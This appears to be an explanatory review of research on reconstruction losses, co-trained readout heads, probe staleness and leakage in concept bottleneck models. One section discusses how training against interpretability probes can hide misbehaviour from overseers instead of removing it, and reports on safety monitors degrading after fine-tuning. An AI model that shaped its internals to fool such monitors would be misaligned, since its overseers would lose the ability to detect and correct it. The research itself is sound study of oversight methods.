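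It is less clear whether the large released autoencoders use such codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the autoencoders' descriptions, shuffled them and translated them into French, and reconstruction got only slightly worse. Denamganaï had an unrelated model reword them and also found little loss. These tests make a code in word order or phrasing unlikely. But a good paraphrase of "Mia at the market" still mentions a market, so it would preserve a code made of false content. The claim-by-claim audit is better evidence on this point, because if reconstruction depends on only a few per cent of specific claims, few false claims can be carrying a code.

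### Rewarding a network for keeping its input

So far, the weights of the network under study have been fixed. If a reconstruction loss can change those weights, it can make the network retain information it would otherwise drop. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, measured how much of a text survives in a single vector, the last layer's hidden state at the last token. Badger trained each network, froze it, then trained a new decoder to regenerate the whole input from that vector. The table gives the share of tokens recovered from 512-token passages for a transformer and a masked mixer, an alternative architecture.

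| Training of the frozen network | Transformer | Masked mixer |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Predicting the next token | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| Regenerating its input | 33.5% | 77.0% |

The decoder recovered hardly more of the input from networks trained to predict the next token than from networks with random weights. Badger argues that predicting the next word well usually takes only a few earlier words, so training doesn't reward the network for keeping the rest in one place. Larger models didn't do much better. For a Llama model with about a billion parameters, the decoder recovered 34.8% of tokens in 16-token inputs but only 5.3% in 512-token inputs.

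Badger counts only the information a decoder can learn to extract with limited computation, roughly 24 hours on an H100 chip. This measure is closer to usable information than to mutual information, so the autoencoder training "added" information only in the sense that such a decoder could extract more. The results are therefore consistent with the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that a language model's last hidden state almost surely determines the entire prompt.

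A model can be trained both to predict the next token and to copy earlier text with only a small loss in prediction accuracy. Badger built models in which an encoder compresses each 256-token chunk of text into one vector and a decoder reads those vectors in place of the earlier chunks. It tested the vectors by having the models repeat a passage. A model trained only to predict the next token got 43.7% of the repeated tokens right, about the same as its 43.2% on new text, so it gained almost nothing from having seen the passage before. Training on both tasks raised copying accuracy to 86.1% and lowered next-token accuracy to 42.1%. A model trained to copy from the vectors alone, without seeing the preceding tokens, got only 50.6% right.

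An encoder trained as an autoencoder and then frozen produced vectors that contained nearly the whole text, but at first they gave the decoder no advantage in copying. The decoder began to use them only after a stage of training in which it had no tokens to rely on, although the same information had been present and decodable before that stage.

Networks have also performed better on their main task when trained with a reconstruction loss. Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction*, trained networks to imitate 30 textbook algorithms step by step. An encoder turns the algorithm's current state, such as which points of a graph it has visited, into hidden vectors, and a processor computes the next state from them. Huang and colleagues added decoders to rebuild the current state from the encoder's output, and the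 average score rose from 83.63% to 87.11%. It reached 88.41% when they masked part of the state and trained the network to fill it in, though that figure takes the best of several masking rates.

The loss probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the encoder also gained a graph neural network, which lets each point use information from its neighbours. With the usual linear encoder, the same loss brought only marginal gains on some tasks. Much of the overall improvement came from graph algorithms, yet their scores stayed stable when Huang and colleagues varied the loss's weight, even to zero. The scores also measure performance on the main task, so they don't establish what a fresh probe could recover from the encoder with and without the loss.

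### How pulling a state towards its copy erases information

If a reader reconstructs a network's hidden states badly, one might train the network to produce states that are easier to reconstruct. The obvious way is to penalise the distance between each hidden state and its reconstruction, and let the gradient update the network.

Suppose a layer stores two numbers, x for wing darkness and y for beak shape. Two black-winged birds have the states (1, 1) and (1, −1). The reader can represent only wings, so it rebuilds both birds as (1, 0). In general it turns (x, y) into (x, 0), which is a projection onto the wing axis. The loss is then

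(x − x)² + (y − 0)² = y²

The gradient is 0 for x and 2y for y. With a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies y by 0.8. After ten steps the birds are at (1, 0.11) and (1, −0.11). After a hundred, y is about ±2 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the loss is practically zero. With exact arithmetic, a probe with enormous weights could still separate the birds. But real units usually mix several features, and 32-bit arithmetic would round off so small a difference when adding it to a number near 1, so the information about their beaks is lost in practice.

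The main task can resist this if it needs the beak. For the first bird, let the task loss be c × (y − 1)², where c measures how much the task depends on beak shape, and give the reconstruction loss a weight of w. The total is lowest at

y = c / (c + w)

With w = 1, y settles at 0.5 if c is 1 but at 0.01 if c is 0.01. The objective therefore does the most damage to content that matters little for the main task, which may be the content an overseer wanted to look up.

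In the transformers trained on synthetic stories, Dingeto found that pulling hidden states towards their own reconstructions removed decodable story content at every strength tested and from every starting point. Perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts text, did not change. Newly trained probes lost accuracy too, so the drop was not just a result of using old probes on changed states. Dingeto concludes that the information was gone. The probes show only that no linear reader could recover it, but that is enough to defeat the purpose of the objective.

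Probes can also fail for a harmless reason, which is that the content is still there but in different directions. When Dingeto continued training a model, existing probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps in all three runs. Probes also failed in all six pairings when moved to a model that differed only in its random seed. A linear map with an offset, fitted to about 7,000 pairs of hidden states, restored the probes in all nine cases. No such map exists after the collapse, so training a fresh probe can distinguish the two cases.

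In both the collapse and the toy example, the network can change the reconstruction target to make it easier to reconstruct. Readout heads trained on external targets, such as the words that occurred in the text, avoid this problem because the network can't change those targets.

### Networks that predict their own hidden states

Self-prediction has the same moving target. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, gave image and text classifiers extra outputs that had to predict the numbers in one or more of their own layers. For n such numbers a and their predictions â, the loss was

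total loss = w₁ × classification loss + (w₂ / n) × ‖â − a‖²

Training can lower the second term by improving the predictions or by making the layer easier to predict. Premakumar and colleagues found signs that the layer became easier to predict. The networks' final-layer weights clustered more closely around zero, and the real log canonical threshold, which estimates how many parameters a network effectively uses, fell. On handwritten digits, the threshold fell further as w₂ rose, and accuracy mostly stayed close to that of the ordinary networks. But the two smallest networks, with 64 and 128 hidden units, often failed to learn the digits at the two highest settings of w₂.

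Premakumar and colleagues interpret this as a network simplifying itself so that it can model itself. The extra loss could also be acting as an ordinary penalty on large activations. If the predictions were always zero, the second term would be just the average squared size of the hidden numbers. The comparison was with networks that had no extra loss, so it can't separate the two explanations. Lower complexity also doesn't establish that a person or a probe can read more from the layer. A layer that gives the same output for every picture is perfectly predictable but contains no information about which picture the network was shown.

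### Changing the geometry without changing the answers

The joint-embedding models described earlier, in which one representation predicts another, have inspired extra losses for language models. In *Representation Without Reward*, Sengupta (2026) tested 22 of these losses while fine-tuning a one-billion-parameter Llama model to turn English descriptions into regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. Some losses straightened the path that hidden states follow from token to token, some spread the states more evenly, and others trained the model to predict one part of the sequence from another.

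Many of the extra losses clearly changed the geometry of the hidden states but barely improved the answers. On the main test, the model without any extra loss produced exactly the right expression 50.67% of the time. The best loss raised this by 2.53 percentage points over three runs, and by 2.00 points in a later repeat. No gain remained statistically significant after Sengupta's correction for the number of comparisons. One loss that penalised curvature cut accuracy to 2.27%.

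A hidden state affects the answer only through the layer that scores possible next tokens. The model picks the top one, so the state's geometry can change a good deal without changing which token scores highest. In a few places, though, small changes are harmful. In Sengupta's first attempts, every extra loss reduced accuracy to zero because it also acted on the state the model uses to predict that its answer is finished. Leaving the last two positions out of the loss solved the problem.

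### Fitting a model to its sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder reads a hidden state by rebuilding it as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers hope that each direction represents one recognisable thing. The rebuilt copy is imperfect, so the model predicts text less well when the copy replaces the real hidden state during a run. The rise in the model's loss measures how much the copy is missing.

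Researchers can reduce that rise by changing the model instead of the reader. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) freezes the autoencoder, inserts it into the model and adds a trainable correction to the weights of the surrounding layers. Each correction is a product of two thin matrices, so it can act along only a few directions. Training brings the modified model's predictions closer to those of the original model. This differs from the collapse above because the training target, the original model's predictions, stays fixed.

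Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, got similar gains by fine-tuning the autoencoder without changing the model. The usual training loss is the squared error of the autoencoder's reconstruction. For the last 25 million training tokens, Karvonen added a second loss that measures how much the reconstruction changes the model's predictions. This removed 20% to 50% of the rise in prediction loss caused by using the reconstruction. Adapters throughout the model did slightly worse, and small linear corrections after the autoencoder's encoder achieved about 60% of the gain. Combining the methods added little.

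The methods' gains were not additive, which suggests that they correct the same error. That error seems simple, since a correction to the autoencoder limited to two directions captured more than half the benefit. It probably comes from the squared-error loss, which penalises mistakes by their size, regardless of how much they affect the model's predictions. On this reading, the adapted model had mostly learned to compensate for a flaw in the autoencoder, and the gains did not require its own representations to become more readable.

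Better predictions did not consistently make the autoencoder more useful for interpretation. In Karvonen's tests on Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuning one common type of autoencoder made it easier to find single directions that matched a known concept, but made the autoencoders worse at removing a misleading correlation from a classifier.

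## What changes when readout heads are trained together with the network?

After reconstruction losses removed content from the story models, Dingeto tried readout heads with fixed targets, in a method called RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors). Linear heads predict facts about the input from the hidden state at one layer. The training loss is the language-modelling loss plus the heads' error multiplied by a weight w.

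Dingeto traces the idea to deep supervision, a 2015 technique that attaches extra classifiers to hidden layers and trains them on the same labels as the main output, as in Inception v3.

### Stories with known content

Dingeto first tried RECAP on small transformers trained from scratch on 120,000 template stories. Each story has a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The heads read layer 4 of 8 at a point in the story where the first three details have appeared and the last two haven't. Later text repeats the name but not the place or the object, so ordinary training does little to make a network carry the place and object forward.

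When the heads were trained with the network, new linear probes recovered the chosen content perfectly in all five runs. Two of those runs used marketplace scenes instead of stories. The language-modelling loss rose by only 0.001 nats. The heads learned nothing about the activity or the ending, as expected, since neither had appeared yet.

### Ordinary text

Template stories give a network little to store, so training with readout heads could do more harm on other text. Dingeto next trained Pythia-160M further on 500 million tokens of ordinary text. For each of K common content words, a linear head on layer 6 predicted whether the word had occurred in the last 64 tokens. Another head predicted which of the K words stood eight tokens back. The targets came from the text itself, so they needed no manual labeling. The matched control saw the same text in the same order, without the heads.

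Dingeto then fitted new linear probes to held-out text and tested them on separate passages. The table gives their AUC for word occurrence, which is the chance that a probe scores a passage containing the word above one without it.

| Target words | Head loss | w | Cost in nats | Fresh-probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | – | – | – | 0.77–0.80 |
| 8 | Plain | 1.0 | 0.047 | 1.00 |
| 64 | Plain | 1.0 | 0.064 | 0.95–0.97 |
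| 64 | Balanced | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.97–0.99 |
| 512 | Balanced | 1.0 | 0.14–0.20 | 0.97–0.99 |

A loss increase of 0.010 nats raises perplexity by about 1%, and an increase of 0.14 to 0.20 nats raises it by 15% to 22%. The 0.010 figure is an average over three pairs of runs, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.015 to +0.034. Heads for 64 words may therefore not raise perplexity at all, or they may raise it by more than 3%. The 512-word heads increase loss much more, perhaps because layer 6 has only 768 numbers to keep all those words readable. But those runs also used ten times the weight w, so the number of words may not be the whole explanation.

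The two plain settings in the table were each run once, and single runs are noisy. When Dingeto lowered w in three steps from 1.0 to 0.03 for the plain 64-word heads, the increase in loss went from 0.064 to 0.027 nats, back up to 0.052 and then to −0.003. At w = 0.03, a newly trained probe still identified the word eight tokens back with 95% accuracy, compared with about 12% in the control. Reading from layer 9 instead of layer 6 also worked, and increased the loss by about 0.01 nats. A non-linear head made the words no more readable than a linear one and increased the loss by about 0.09 nats.

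### When a head's loss falls and nothing becomes readable

With 512 target words and the plain loss, the heads' error fell during training because they learned to predict "absent" every time. Newly trained probes could not read any of the target words from the network's representations.

If a word occurs in 1.5% of passages, a readout head that ignores the hidden state and always gives the word a probability of 1.5% has an average loss of 0.08 nats, compared with 0.69 for an untrained head that always gives 50%. The head can therefore make most of its possible improvement without using the hidden state, which leaves only a weak gradient to change the network.

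The balanced loss multiplies the error on passages that contain the word by one over the word's frequency, with the multiplier capped at 100. In this example the multiplier is about 67, and a head that gives the same answer for every passage has a loss of at least about 1.38. To get well below that, the head has to distinguish passages that contain the word from those that don't. With the balanced loss, all 512 words became readable.

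A head can also learn to read something real that isn't what its designers wanted. In *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) split language models into blocks with a stop-gradient between them, so each lower block learned only from its own head. In one test, they split a 125-million-parameter model into two blocks. The lower block's head had to pick out the block's own later hidden state from among states at other positions in the same text. They wanted the block to carry information about what comes next.

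The head's loss fell as low as 0.09 nats, compared with 8.3 for guessing. But a transformer's hidden states also encode their position in the text, and position alone was enough to identify the right state. The model's final prediction loss stalled at about 7.25 nats, compared with about 2.9 when the lower block's head predicted the next token.

Moon and colleagues then drew the wrong candidates from the same position in other texts and added a next-token loss. Position alone could now lower the matching loss only to about 2.8, but the loss fell to about 0.5 because the hidden states also contained information that roughly identified the document. This model predicted text 0.154 nats worse than one trained in the normal way. With the same kind of head trained only on the next token, the gap was 0.028 nats. They ran each configuration once, but put the variation between runs at only about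 0.0025 nats.

Even a head with a sensible target can limit a network's performance if it supplies the whole training signal. With next-token heads and four blocks, the added loss rose from 0.028 to 0.078 nats, and the later blocks barely improved on the first block's predictions. In RECAP, the main loss still trains every layer below the output, which may be one reason its 64-word heads reduce performance so little.

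### From readable states to true sentences

Once the content was readable, Dingeto trained new natural language autoencoders on the story models. Without RECAP, 733 of the verbaliser's 1,200 claims about names, places and objects in one run were false, while none were false with RECAP. For the story of Mia in the forest with a compass, the description now had the right place and object, and changing either lowered the reconstruction score by about 0.3. The private codes had also disappeared. The description still invented an ending, but changing the ending did not affect the score.

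The improvement on Pythia-160M was only partial. Across three RECAP runs, 44% to 46% of the words the verbaliser named were in the text, compared with about 6% for the control. The verbaliser also named more of the words in the text, 29% compared with 7% for the control. But many false words still affected the reconstruction. The share of claims that the reconstruction depended on was 0.33 higher than the share that were true, compared with 0.42 higher in the control.

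Turning the hidden state into sentences seems to lose much of the information. When Dingeto set a fresh probe to find the same share of the words as the verbaliser, about 80% of the words the probe picked were correct. Dingeto then redesigned the verbaliser and reconstructor so that the words could be read from the reader's own hidden state about as well, but only 56% to 63% of the words in the reader's text were correct. Using a larger reader and rewarding truth directly didn't close the gap.

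The verbaliser's sentences can still be useful if a probe checks them. On the RECAP model, a fresh probe ranked true claims above false ones with an AUC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 on the control.

### Readable but apparently unused

RECAP made only the chosen words more readable. Dingeto also probed for words that no head had learned to predict, and the scores for those words stayed at the control's level in all eight runs with heads. In the story models, training heads on only part of the content made the rest harder to read, lowering its scores from 0.21–0.27 to 0.10–0.15. That result came from a single seed and didn't recur in Pythia-160M.

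The model's output also seems to depend very little on the newly readable content. Dingeto reports that patching the layer (replacing its hidden state during a run) changed the model's behaviour by only about 0.003. The paper lists this result among its limitations without giving a unit or describing the test, so the number is weak evidence on its own.

Better evidence comes from removing the heads. Dingeto continued to train the 64-word model on new text with the language-modelling loss alone and fitted fresh probes at each stage. Accuracy at naming the word eight tokens back fell from 99% to 32% within 250 steps and to 17% after 2,000, close to the control's 12% to 15%. The AUC for word occurrence fell from about 0.99 to 0.84 and then 0.80. Text from the original source gave the same result, so the change of text didn't cause the drop.

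If the model had relied on this readable copy to predict text, the language-modelling loss should have helped to preserve it. Its quick decay suggests that only the heads were maintaining it. Applying the head loss at every tenth step preserved most of it, with 89% accuracy on the word eight tokens back and an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90 for word occurrence. Each of these runs used one seed, and Dingeto tested the heads on only one pretrained model, Pythia-160M.

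It is harder to tell whether the heads added information or re-expressed information that was already there, because all the probes were linear and a more flexible probe might have found the same words in the control.

### Why a frozen probe goes stale

In that experiment, even fresh probes could no longer recover the words. More often, a probe stops working because the information has moved. Ordinary training scores only the output, so a fact can move away from the direction where a probe first found it. In the earlier rotation example, unit a responded to black wings until the rotation replaced it with (a − b)/√2. A frozen probe on that unit now reads a mixture of wings and beaks, even though the network's output is unchanged. A head trained together with the network avoids this because each training step adjusts both.

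An affine map, which is a matrix plus an offset, can repair a stale probe without any labels. One runs the same inputs through the old and new versions of the network and collects pairs of states, h and h′. One then fits A and c so that

A h′ + c ≈ h

and gives the left-hand side to the old probe. The old states serve as the targets, so someone has to keep the old network or a record of its states. A map of this kind restored Dingeto's stale probes, whereas a pure rotation recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. Nearly full recovery took a map that could also stretch the states, acting along 16 to 64 directions.

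*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found the same problem in safety probes for two larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Duan froze each probe, updated the model and counted how often the probe's AUC fell by at least 0.05. This happened in 1.9% of cases after quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely, but in 43% to 54% after fine-tuning. Probes for personal data were the most fragile. Probes that separate unsafe requests from similar-looking safe ones held up best, even when the fine-tuning targeted refusals.

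The information had usually survived. Retrained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC in the 42 cases that Duan checked. Of a larger set of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and realignment without labels was enough for all of them. The standard was lenient, since a probe passed if it regained half of its lost AUC or reached an AUC above 0.70, but the typical repair was much better than that. Probes for personal data returned to an AUC between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates.

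Fine-tuning thus moved the properties that Duan monitored, but it left little of RECAP's word lists for any linear reader to recover. This may be because a chat model needs to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones to respond, but does not need a list of recent words.

### A head that detects invented names

Heads can also target properties of what a model writes. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained heads to flag made-up names, dates and citations. Another language model had used web search to label these in thousands of finished answers. The researchers froze the network in one version and, in the other, trained the head together with low-rank adapters, which make small corrections to the weights of all the layers before the head.

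For Llama-3.1-8B, the adapters raised the AUC from 0.854 to 0.894. But this is the co-trained head's own score on new answers, so it isn't clear how much a fresh probe would gain. The adapters also give the head several layers of extra computation, which could improve detection even if the original model's states were no easier to read.

Without a limit on changes to the output, the adapters mostly made the model's behaviour worse. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 70.9% to 63.4%, and a judge model preferred its answers to the original's only 35.9% of the time. Obeso and colleagues then added a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the adapted model's word probabilities move from the original's. With a suitable penalty strength, MMLU accuracy was 71.2%, the judge preferred the adapted model's answers 52.8% of the time, and the AUC was still 0.890. The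 adapted model thus kept about nine-tenths of the gain in detection with almost no change in its output.

Obeso and colleagues also noticed that some adapted models became more cautious. One misnamed a referee but added that it couldn't confirm the name. Another started to list references for a medical claim, then wrote that it couldn't find the studies. The loss didn't directly reward this caution, since the training answers were fixed. The evidence is a handful of examples, and the effect appeared only when the restraint was weak and the head read the final layer. The output layer reads the same state, which may be why changes made for the head affected the text so directly.

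### Can a reader also be a training signal?

Some writers on AI safety object to using readers in training at all. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes two of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky warned in 2022 that "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". Zvi Mowshowitz called the practice "The Most Forbidden Technique" in 2025. Overseers rely on the reader to detect misbehaviour. If the reader's score also enters the loss, training favours any change that improves the score, including changes that only hide the misbehaviour. Mowshowitz therefore wants developers to train on a model's final output alone and keep the reader for inspection.

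This argument applies most directly when the loss penalises what the readout detects. Such training can stop a probe from detecting a behaviour without removing the behaviour. RECAP and the hallucination heads instead train the readout to predict fixed facts or labels correctly, so making that information unreadable would raise the loss. Dingeto presents this as an alternative to training against a monitor. It requires knowing the right answers during training, which is easy for recent words but much harder for a model's intentions.

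There is also evidence that a penalty can change a model's behaviour and still leave that behaviour readable. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes fine-tuning in which probes supplied the signal for better behaviour and were updated after every step. Qwen3-14B's honesty score on a test of whether a model contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. Fresh linear probes still distinguished honest from dishonest answers with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before training. For harmful answers, tested on two other models, fresh probes scored 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 before.

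The training sometimes changed behaviour in unintended ways. The models trained against harmfulness probes explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. They often steered towards a harmless topic or produced broken text instead. The models trained for honesty didn't have this problem, and their answers stayed coherent.

Training on outputs also relies on an imperfect measure of what developers want, so the case for a complete ban depends on whether internal readers fail sooner or more harmfully than output measures do. Fresh probes test part of this, because they would do badly if training had hidden a property from linear readers in general. But they need labelled examples, and a property readable in those examples could still be hidden in situations nobody has labelled.

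## Do concept bottlenecks make a network reason with the named concepts?

RECAP's heads made words readable in a language model whose output hardly seemed to depend on them. In a concept bottleneck, the output has to depend on the readable units because it is computed only from them. However, a unit labelled "black wings" may hold other details that help identify the bird, as well as whether its wings are black.

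The name "concept bottleneck" comes from Koh and colleagues, but in 2009 researchers were already recognising faces and animals from lists of attributes. As *CHOQOLATE* (2026) recounts, the early methods needed concept labels for every training example. Models that match images with text have since removed that need.

### Three ways to train a bottleneck

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first part, g, predicts concept values from the input x, and the second part, f, predicts the answer from those values alone:

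ĉ = g(x) and ŷ = f(ĉ)

Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train them:

- In independent training, g learns to predict the labelled concepts and f learns to predict the answer from the true labels. The two parts first work together after training.
- In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, including its mistakes.
- In joint training, both learn together from the task loss plus w times the concept loss, so errors in the answer also change g.

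Besides the birds, they used 36,369 knee x-rays. The model graded arthritis from 0 to 3, and its concepts were ten features that radiologists assess, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The table gives errors on new images, with root mean square errors for the x-rays. The ordinary network's concept errors come from linear probes.

| Training | Arthritis grade | X-ray features | Bird species | Bird attributes |
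|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |
| Ordinary plus a concept loss on its last layer | 0.425 | – | 16.2% | – |

The bottleneck did not increase the error on the x-rays, and the sequential model needed about a quarter of the training images to match the ordinary network. On the birds, joint training added 2.4 percentage points to the error, and the other two methods added more than six. Adding the concept loss without a bottleneck slightly reduced the error on both tasks.

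The x-rays are also better evidence than the bird data of what the ordinary network had already learned. Bird attributes follow from the species, but radiologists assessed each knee separately, so two knees with the same grade can have different features. Linear probes on the ordinary network still predicted those features with an average correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.84 for the bottleneck. Much of the concept information was therefore decodable without concept training. The bottleneck made more of it decodable, but linear probes alone can't show whether it added information or only made existing information easier to decode.

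Concept whitening, which Zhi Chen, Yijie Bei and Cynthia Rudin proposed in 2020, mainly realigns a layer's axes. It applies a linear map that makes the units uncorrelated and gives them equal variance, then rotates the result so that examples of each concept mostly activate one chosen unit. New weights in the next layer could undo both steps, so the steps alone only re-express the information in the layer, as the wing-and-beak rotation does. Training the other weights at the same time can change the information itself. The output can still depend on every unit in the layer, including unlabeled ones.

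### Correcting the concepts by hand

Koh and colleagues tested whether the answer depends on the concepts by simulating an expert who corrects the predicted concept values. They replaced predicted values with true ones, a few at a time, and recomputed the answer with f. On the x-rays, correcting two of the ten features lowered the error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

How much corrections helped depended on how the model was trained. The independent model gained the most from having all ten features corrected, since its f had learned from true labels. A joint model with w = 0.01 got slightly worse when true values replaced its own. Its concept units did not match their labels well, and f had learned to rely on the other information in them. Corrections also helped less when f was a single linear layer instead of a small network, even though the model predicted concepts about as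 well. Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

Correcting concepts in the sequential and joint bird models posed a further problem. In these models, f reads each concept's raw score, which can be any number, so a true label of "present" doesn't correspond to a particular value. Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the unit's training values for "present" and the 5th for "absent". Corrections did not help the joint model, the most accurate of the three. When the researchers trained a joint model whose f read probabilities instead, corrections worked better, but the species error before any correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. Even the successful bird results are optimistic about how well corrections work, because the simulated expert never made mistakes and every bird of a species had the same "true" attributes.

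Another of their experiments gives better evidence that the bottleneck changed the computation. They cut birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. Each species had its own kind of background in training, such as a forest path, and they reassigned the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misnamed 62.7% of the birds, and the joint bottleneck still misnamed 48.2%. Several species share each attribute, so an attribute appeared against many backgrounds during training and the background was a poor clue to it. The bottleneck network evidently relied less on the background.

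Even when a model relies less on the background, its "beak" unit may respond to something other than the beak. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) traced predictions back to parts of the input and found that the concepts matched nothing meaningful in it. This can easily happen with the bird labels, because a unit can predict black wings from anything that identifies a crow.

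### Defining leakage

Suppose a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, and one of its concepts is the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but no concept covers that. Training can then cause the model to encode signs of spread in the value for grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would unknowingly change that information too, and could get a recommendation that makes no medical sense.

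This example comes from Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, who also give a formal definition. Let Cᵢ be the true label of concept i, Ĉᵢ its predicted value and Y the correct answer. The concept leaks information about the task if

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

that is, if the predicted value reveals more about the answer than the true label does. Their leakage score is the difference divided by H(Y), or zero if the difference is negative. For leakage between concepts, they compare I(Ĉᵢ; Ĉⱼ) with I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ), after dividing each by the geometric mean of the two entropies. If "black wings" and "hooked beak" predict each other better as model outputs than as true labels, at least one of them carries something extra.

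A model can leak even when all its predictions are correct. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of simple 3D shapes, one with w = 0.1 and the other with w = 0.01. Both predicted every concept and every answer correctly. The researchers replaced each model's predicted concepts with the true values and compared its accuracy with that of an f trained on true values. The model with w = 0.1 matched it, but the model with w = 0.01 fell 67 percentage points short. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the task-leakage score and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. Raising w reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and when w was above about 10, the models often learned the main task badly.

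The score can miss some leakage. It examines one concept at a time, but two values could reveal the answer only in combination, just as neither of two random bits alone reveals their exclusive-or. A value could also lose some information about its own concept and gain an equal amount of other information, which would leave the difference at zero.

### Odd or even?

A 2021 experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues shows leakage clearly. *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) describes and repeats it. The task is to tell whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, and the only two concepts are "this is a 3" and "this is a 4". Mahinpei and colleagues removed every 3 and 4 from the training and test images. Both concept labels are then 0 for every image, so they carry no information about whether the digit is odd or even (I(C; Y)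 = 0). A model that used only these concepts would be right about half the time, but the bottleneck model was right about 69% of the time.

Lockhart and colleagues got 67.3% accuracy in their own runs. When they rounded each concept value to 0 or 1 before passing it on, accuracy fell to 50.5%. For a balanced yes-or-no question, 67.3% accuracy requires at least 0.06 nats of information about the answer, out of a possible 0.69. All of that information must have come from the fractional concept values, since the true labels contained no information about the answer.

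With the 3s and 4s put back, the model scored 59.6% with rounded values and 64.2% with unrounded ones. A model using only the concepts should score about 60%, because it can get the 3s and 4s right, which are about a fifth of the digits, and guess the rest correctly half the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6).

In these runs, the concept network learned only from concept labels, so errors in the odd-or-even answer never changed it. Joint training can encourage leakage, but these values leaked even without it.

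### Why fractions leak and what rounding costs

A smaller example from Lockhart and colleagues shows how. Each data point is a position on a plane, and the points form four groups. The concept is 1 for the two groups above the horizontal axis and 0 for the two below. A simple concept unit takes a point's height and squeezes it into a value between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−height)). At the centres of the groups, this gives:

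| Centre of group | True concept | Answer | Predicted concept value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −2) | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 0.27 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.73 |
| (−1, 2) | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |

The true concept value doesn't help predict the answer, because each value occurs equally often with each answer. But the predicted values still separate all four groups, because they reflect how far each point lies from the boundary. A second network can learn to answer 0 for predicted values of 0.12 and 0.73, and 1 for 0.27 and 0.88. With points scattered around these centres, a classifier got 85.6% of answers right using the fractional values and 49.5% after they were rounded to 0 or 1.

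Rounding also discards uncertainty that can help predict the answer. Lockhart and colleagues built another dataset in which all points with the answer 0 came from a region where nobody could tell the concept's value, so uncertainty about the concept was a clue to the answer. Accuracy on this dataset was 99.7% with fractional concept values and 51.9% with rounded ones.

As a compromise, they ran the concept network many times with different units randomly switched off, rounded the result of each run, and averaged the rounded values. Accuracy was 95.2% on the uncertain data but stayed near chance on the four groups and on the digits without 3s and 4s. The method worked less well when the uncertainty was slight. It scored 59.5% on a version of the four groups in which two of them barely overlapped, compared with 99.5% for ordinary fractions.

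### Was there ever a bottleneck?

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that leakage follows from the training objective. The concept loss rewards a unit for containing its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else. A unit could even encode the whole picture and still have a perfect concept loss, as long as the concept remained readable.

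They therefore added an information-bottleneck term, which penalises information about the input that the concept's label doesn't explain. In their version, each yes-or-no concept has a target of +3 when present and −3 when absent, and the loss grows with the squared distance between the value of the concept's unit and its target. Random noise added to the unit makes small deviations from the target hard to read. A unit that always hit its target exactly would encode only whether its concept was present.

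To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues left some known features, such as the floor colour in a picture, out of the concept list. They then trained new classifiers to predict those features from the true concepts, with and without the model's hidden units. Leakage is the share of the uncertainty about a feature that adding the hidden units removed. The table compares a standard bottleneck with the strongest version of the new penalty.

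| Images | Leakage, ordinary network | Leakage, bottleneck | Leakage, with penalty | Accuracy, bottleneck | Accuracy, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm (MPI3D) | 35.0% | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| 3D shapes (Shapes3D) | 45.5% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 19.8% | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
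| Animals (AwA2) | 1.5% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

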